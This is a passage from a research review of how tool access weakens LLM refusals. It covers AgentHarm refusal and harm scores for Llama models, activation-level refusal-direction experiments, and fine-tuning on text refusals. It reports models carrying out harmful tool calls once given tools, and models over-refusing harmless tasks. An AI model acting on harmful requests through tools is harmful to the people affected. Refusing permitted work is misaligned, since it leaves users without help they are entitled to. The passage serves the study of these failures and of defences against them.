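| Tools available, instruction to answer in prose | 55.1% | 71.5% |
| The same, with a system message that tells the model to use tools | 39.5% | 64.2% |
| Tools available, instruction to call them | 9.6% | 60.7% |

Adding the tools weakened the model's refusals, even when the instruction was to answer in prose, but describing the model as an agent did not. The 8B model refused almost every task in chat but carried out about nine in ten when told to use its tools. The 70B model kept about two thirds of its refusals, which fits Meta's finding that larger models were easier to make safe.

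Some of the refusals in the chat condition may have been unrelated to harm, because the tasks ask for actions, such as sending a message, that a model can't perform without tools. Rodríguez and colleagues left out replies that mentioned only the missing tools, but counted refusals that gave no reason. These unexplained refusals made up 65% of the 8B model's replies to harmful tasks in chat and 71% of the 70B model's.

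The same rule counts 32% of the 8B's replies to harmless tasks in chat as refusals, and 25% of the 70B's. With the agent system message but no tools, these rates rise to 51% and 66%. The models were probably declining many tasks because they had no way to do them. The table therefore overstates how much safety is lost when the tools are added, though this is unlikely to fully explain the 8B's fall to 9.6%.

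The 8B's refusal rate also depends on the set-up. In a separate test, the agents could work through each task over several turns with the benchmark's own tools. On the full set of tasks, 31.6% of the 8B's runs ended in a refusal, compared with 7.5% when it could reply only once. The 70B's rates were close, at 65.9% over several turns and 59.5% with a single reply.

Under the standard scoring of *AgentHarm*, a run marked as refused may already contain harmful tool calls. According to *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), the benchmark's judge reads every message in a run and marks the task as refused if it finds a refusal anywhere, even after several tool calls. The refusal rate therefore has to be read together with the benchmark's harm score.

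The harm scores narrow the difference between the two Llama models. Among runs in which the model called the harmful tool, the 8B met 46% of the criteria for success on average and the 70B met 72%. If every run without a final refusal included such a call, the expected harm scores would be

8B: (1 − 0.316) × 0.458 ≈ 0.31

70B: (1 − 0.659) × 0.717 ≈ 0.24

The 8B model refused less than half as often, but the expected harm was only moderately higher because the model was worse at the tasks. In the tests of agents with padded prompts, the agents' lack of ability also limited the harm when refusals fell.

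### What tools change inside the model

Both teams also looked at the models' activations to find out why refusals fail. Gupta and colleagues used a method that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024, based on a refusal direction, a direction in the activations associated with refusing. They recorded the activations at the last token before the reply, averaged them over harmful chat prompts and over harmless ones, and took the difference:

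r = (harmful average − harmless average) ÷ length of the difference

Dividing by the length gives r a length of 1. For any new prompt with activations x, the refusal activation is the dot product x · r, which measures how far x extends along r. The researchers did this for each layer and, among the layers between 35% and 85% of the way through the network, automatically chose the one with the largest difference. In Llama 3.1 70B, this was layer 67 of 80.

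Despite its name, this direction separates harmful from harmless requests, not refused from answered ones. As a check, they calculated a second direction from harmful requests the model had refused and harmful requests it had answered. In Llama, the cosine between the two directions was 0.69, so the directions are quite similar but not the same.

Adding tools lowered the average refusal activation on harmful requests in four of the five models. In Llama, the fifth, the change could easily have been due to chance. Within each model, prompts with a lower activation were more likely to lead to an unsafe call. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case has a lower activation than a randomly chosen safe one, and random guessing would give 0.5. It ranged from 0.76 to 0.86 across the five models and was highest for Llama.

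A good prediction doesn't establish that the activation controls the call. Obviously harmful wording, for instance, could raise the activation and separately make a call less likely. Gupta and colleagues therefore changed the activation directly. In activation patching, they gave the model the prompt with tools but reset its refusal activation to the value from the matching chat prompt:

x′ = x + (chat activation − tool activation) × r

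The patch changed only the component along r. If the tools caused unsafe calls only by lowering that component, the patch should have prevented them. It prevented 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 20% to 34% of those by Qwen, Mistral and Command R. In all five models, the patch worked mostly by stopping the model from making any call, rather than by making the call safe.

For Llama, the patch prevented 13% of unsafe calls, about 24 of 183. In most of the prevented cases, the model made no call. Of the calls it still made, 96% were unsafe. This weak effect isn't surprising, because tools hadn't lowered Llama's average refusal activation, so the patch had little to restore.

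Removing the direction completely reduced Llama's unsafe calls from 45% to 36% of prompts, although removal should have increased them if the direction restrained harmful actions. Total tool calls also fell, from 74% to about 57%. Moderately strengthening the direction reduced unsafe calls from 52% to 36%, but tool use on harmless requests fell from 93% to 71% and refusals of those requests rose from 3% to 23%. A stronger setting almost eliminated unsafe calls, but the model then used a tool for only 12% of harmless requests.

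The choice of refusal direction may be part of the problem. Arditi and colleagues accept a direction only if removing it barely changes the model's predictions on harmless prompts. Only Command R's direction passed this check at the chosen layer, although 11 of Llama's 41 candidate layers would have passed. The direction for chat may also be the wrong one to use with tools. When Gupta and colleagues recalculated Llama's direction from prompts with tools, its cosine similarity with the chat direction was only 0.21.

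Rodríguez and colleagues found nearly the same separation with different prompts (cosine 0.26 for the 70B and 0.22 for the 8B). Information about harm was still present, since the direction they had calculated from chats also distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with tools (AUC 0.89 for the 70B and 0.81 for the 8B). When they compared prompts with similar readings on a shared harm direction, the models refused less often with tools, especially when the reading was low. The models seemed to need a stronger indication of harm to refuse with tools.

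They also tested whether tools weaken the harm signal in particular. Harm readings were lower for prompts with tools, but activations shifted just as far along most of 400 random directions. In both Llama models, the shift along the harm direction was smaller than the typical random shift. Tools apparently change activations in general rather than the harm signal specifically. Gupta and colleagues didn't make this comparison for the drops they measured in the other four models, so those drops may not be specific to refusal either.

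This differs from the results for long documents and gradual conversations, where some of the evidence suggested that Llama no longer recognized the harm. With tools, Llama's activations still contain the information that a request is harmful, but that information leads to a refusal less often. Researchers can sometimes find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use, so this evidence is limited. If the result is right, training on more harmful requests may help less than training on examples that show the model how to respond to them when it has tools.

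### Does training on text refusals reduce harmful calls?

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that partly separate processes produce a model's text and its tool calls, and that safety training has mainly changed the text. If the processes were completely separate, training a model only on written refusals would not affect its tool calls.

Nawal and colleagues tested this with their web page task. Before any further training, Llama 3.1 8B called the tool for 70.3% of the harmful requests. It called the tool for every request to summarize the same pages, and for every request that concerned the same harmful topic but had a protective or educational purpose. So the released model already withheld some calls, and it did so because of what the user wanted done, not because of the topic. When it made no call, it never gave a harmful answer from memory, whereas Mistral 7B did in 64.5% of such cases.

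They then fine-tuned each of the seven models on 80 harmful requests with short written refusals and 80 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The data contained no tool descriptions or tool calls, and none of the harmful requests appeared in the test. These are the shares of requests for which four of the models called the tool:

| Model | Harmful requests, before | Harmful requests, after | Harmless requests, after |
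|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes 3 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |

Training on text alone cut the share of harmful requests for which Llama 3.1 8B called the tool by about 20 percentage points, with almost no loss of harmless tool use. This is direct evidence that refusal transfers from text to tool calls, since the new refusals it was trained on were short, single-turn and in prose. The transfer was clearly incomplete, because the model still made the call for half of the harmful requests.

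Hermes 3 improved much more than Meta's model. The 80 extra examples may have added less to Meta's model because it had already received extensive refusal training. But that doesn't explain why Hermes made fewer harmful calls than Meta's model after the extra training. Meta's tool-use data may have made its model more likely to call a tool whenever a request seems to need one.

The other three models didn't provide a usable test. Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests too, and Qwen2.5 7B began repeating tool-call tokens. Nawal and colleagues describe the experiment as a pilot, and they trained each model once, with the same settings. Llama's drop is probably real, because with 296 harmful requests, the random choice of requests could explain a difference of only about eight points. A second training run could still give a noticeably different figure.

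Like Huang and colleagues' experiment with long prompts, this one measures only the effect of training on additional refusals, since the models had already learned to refuse. It also didn't include a model trained on only the 80 ordinary instructions, so fine-tuning of any kind could have made the models less likely to use tools. Llama's 99.0% on harmless requests suggests that this was not the main cause of the result.

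The tool in this test only reads a page, so a call isn't always harmful in itself. Before the extra training, 60.1% of Llama's replies after such calls were harmful according to the main judge, and 24.0% were harmful on a stricter standard that counted only explicitly prohibited content. Refusals learned from text may carry over differently to much more serious actions than fetching a page, such as making a payment or deleting a file.

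To find out how much the missing tool examples matter, researchers would also need to train copies on refusals of tool calls. Nawal and colleagues recommend comparing models trained on written refusals, on withheld calls and on both, with equal amounts of training. *AgentAlign* (2025), which examines safety training designed for agents, uses *AgentHarm* to measure how different parts of the training data affect refusal rates and task scores on both harmful and harmless requests. The harmless requests are needed because a model that lost all tool use, as Granite did, would seem to have improved if it were tested only on harmful ones.
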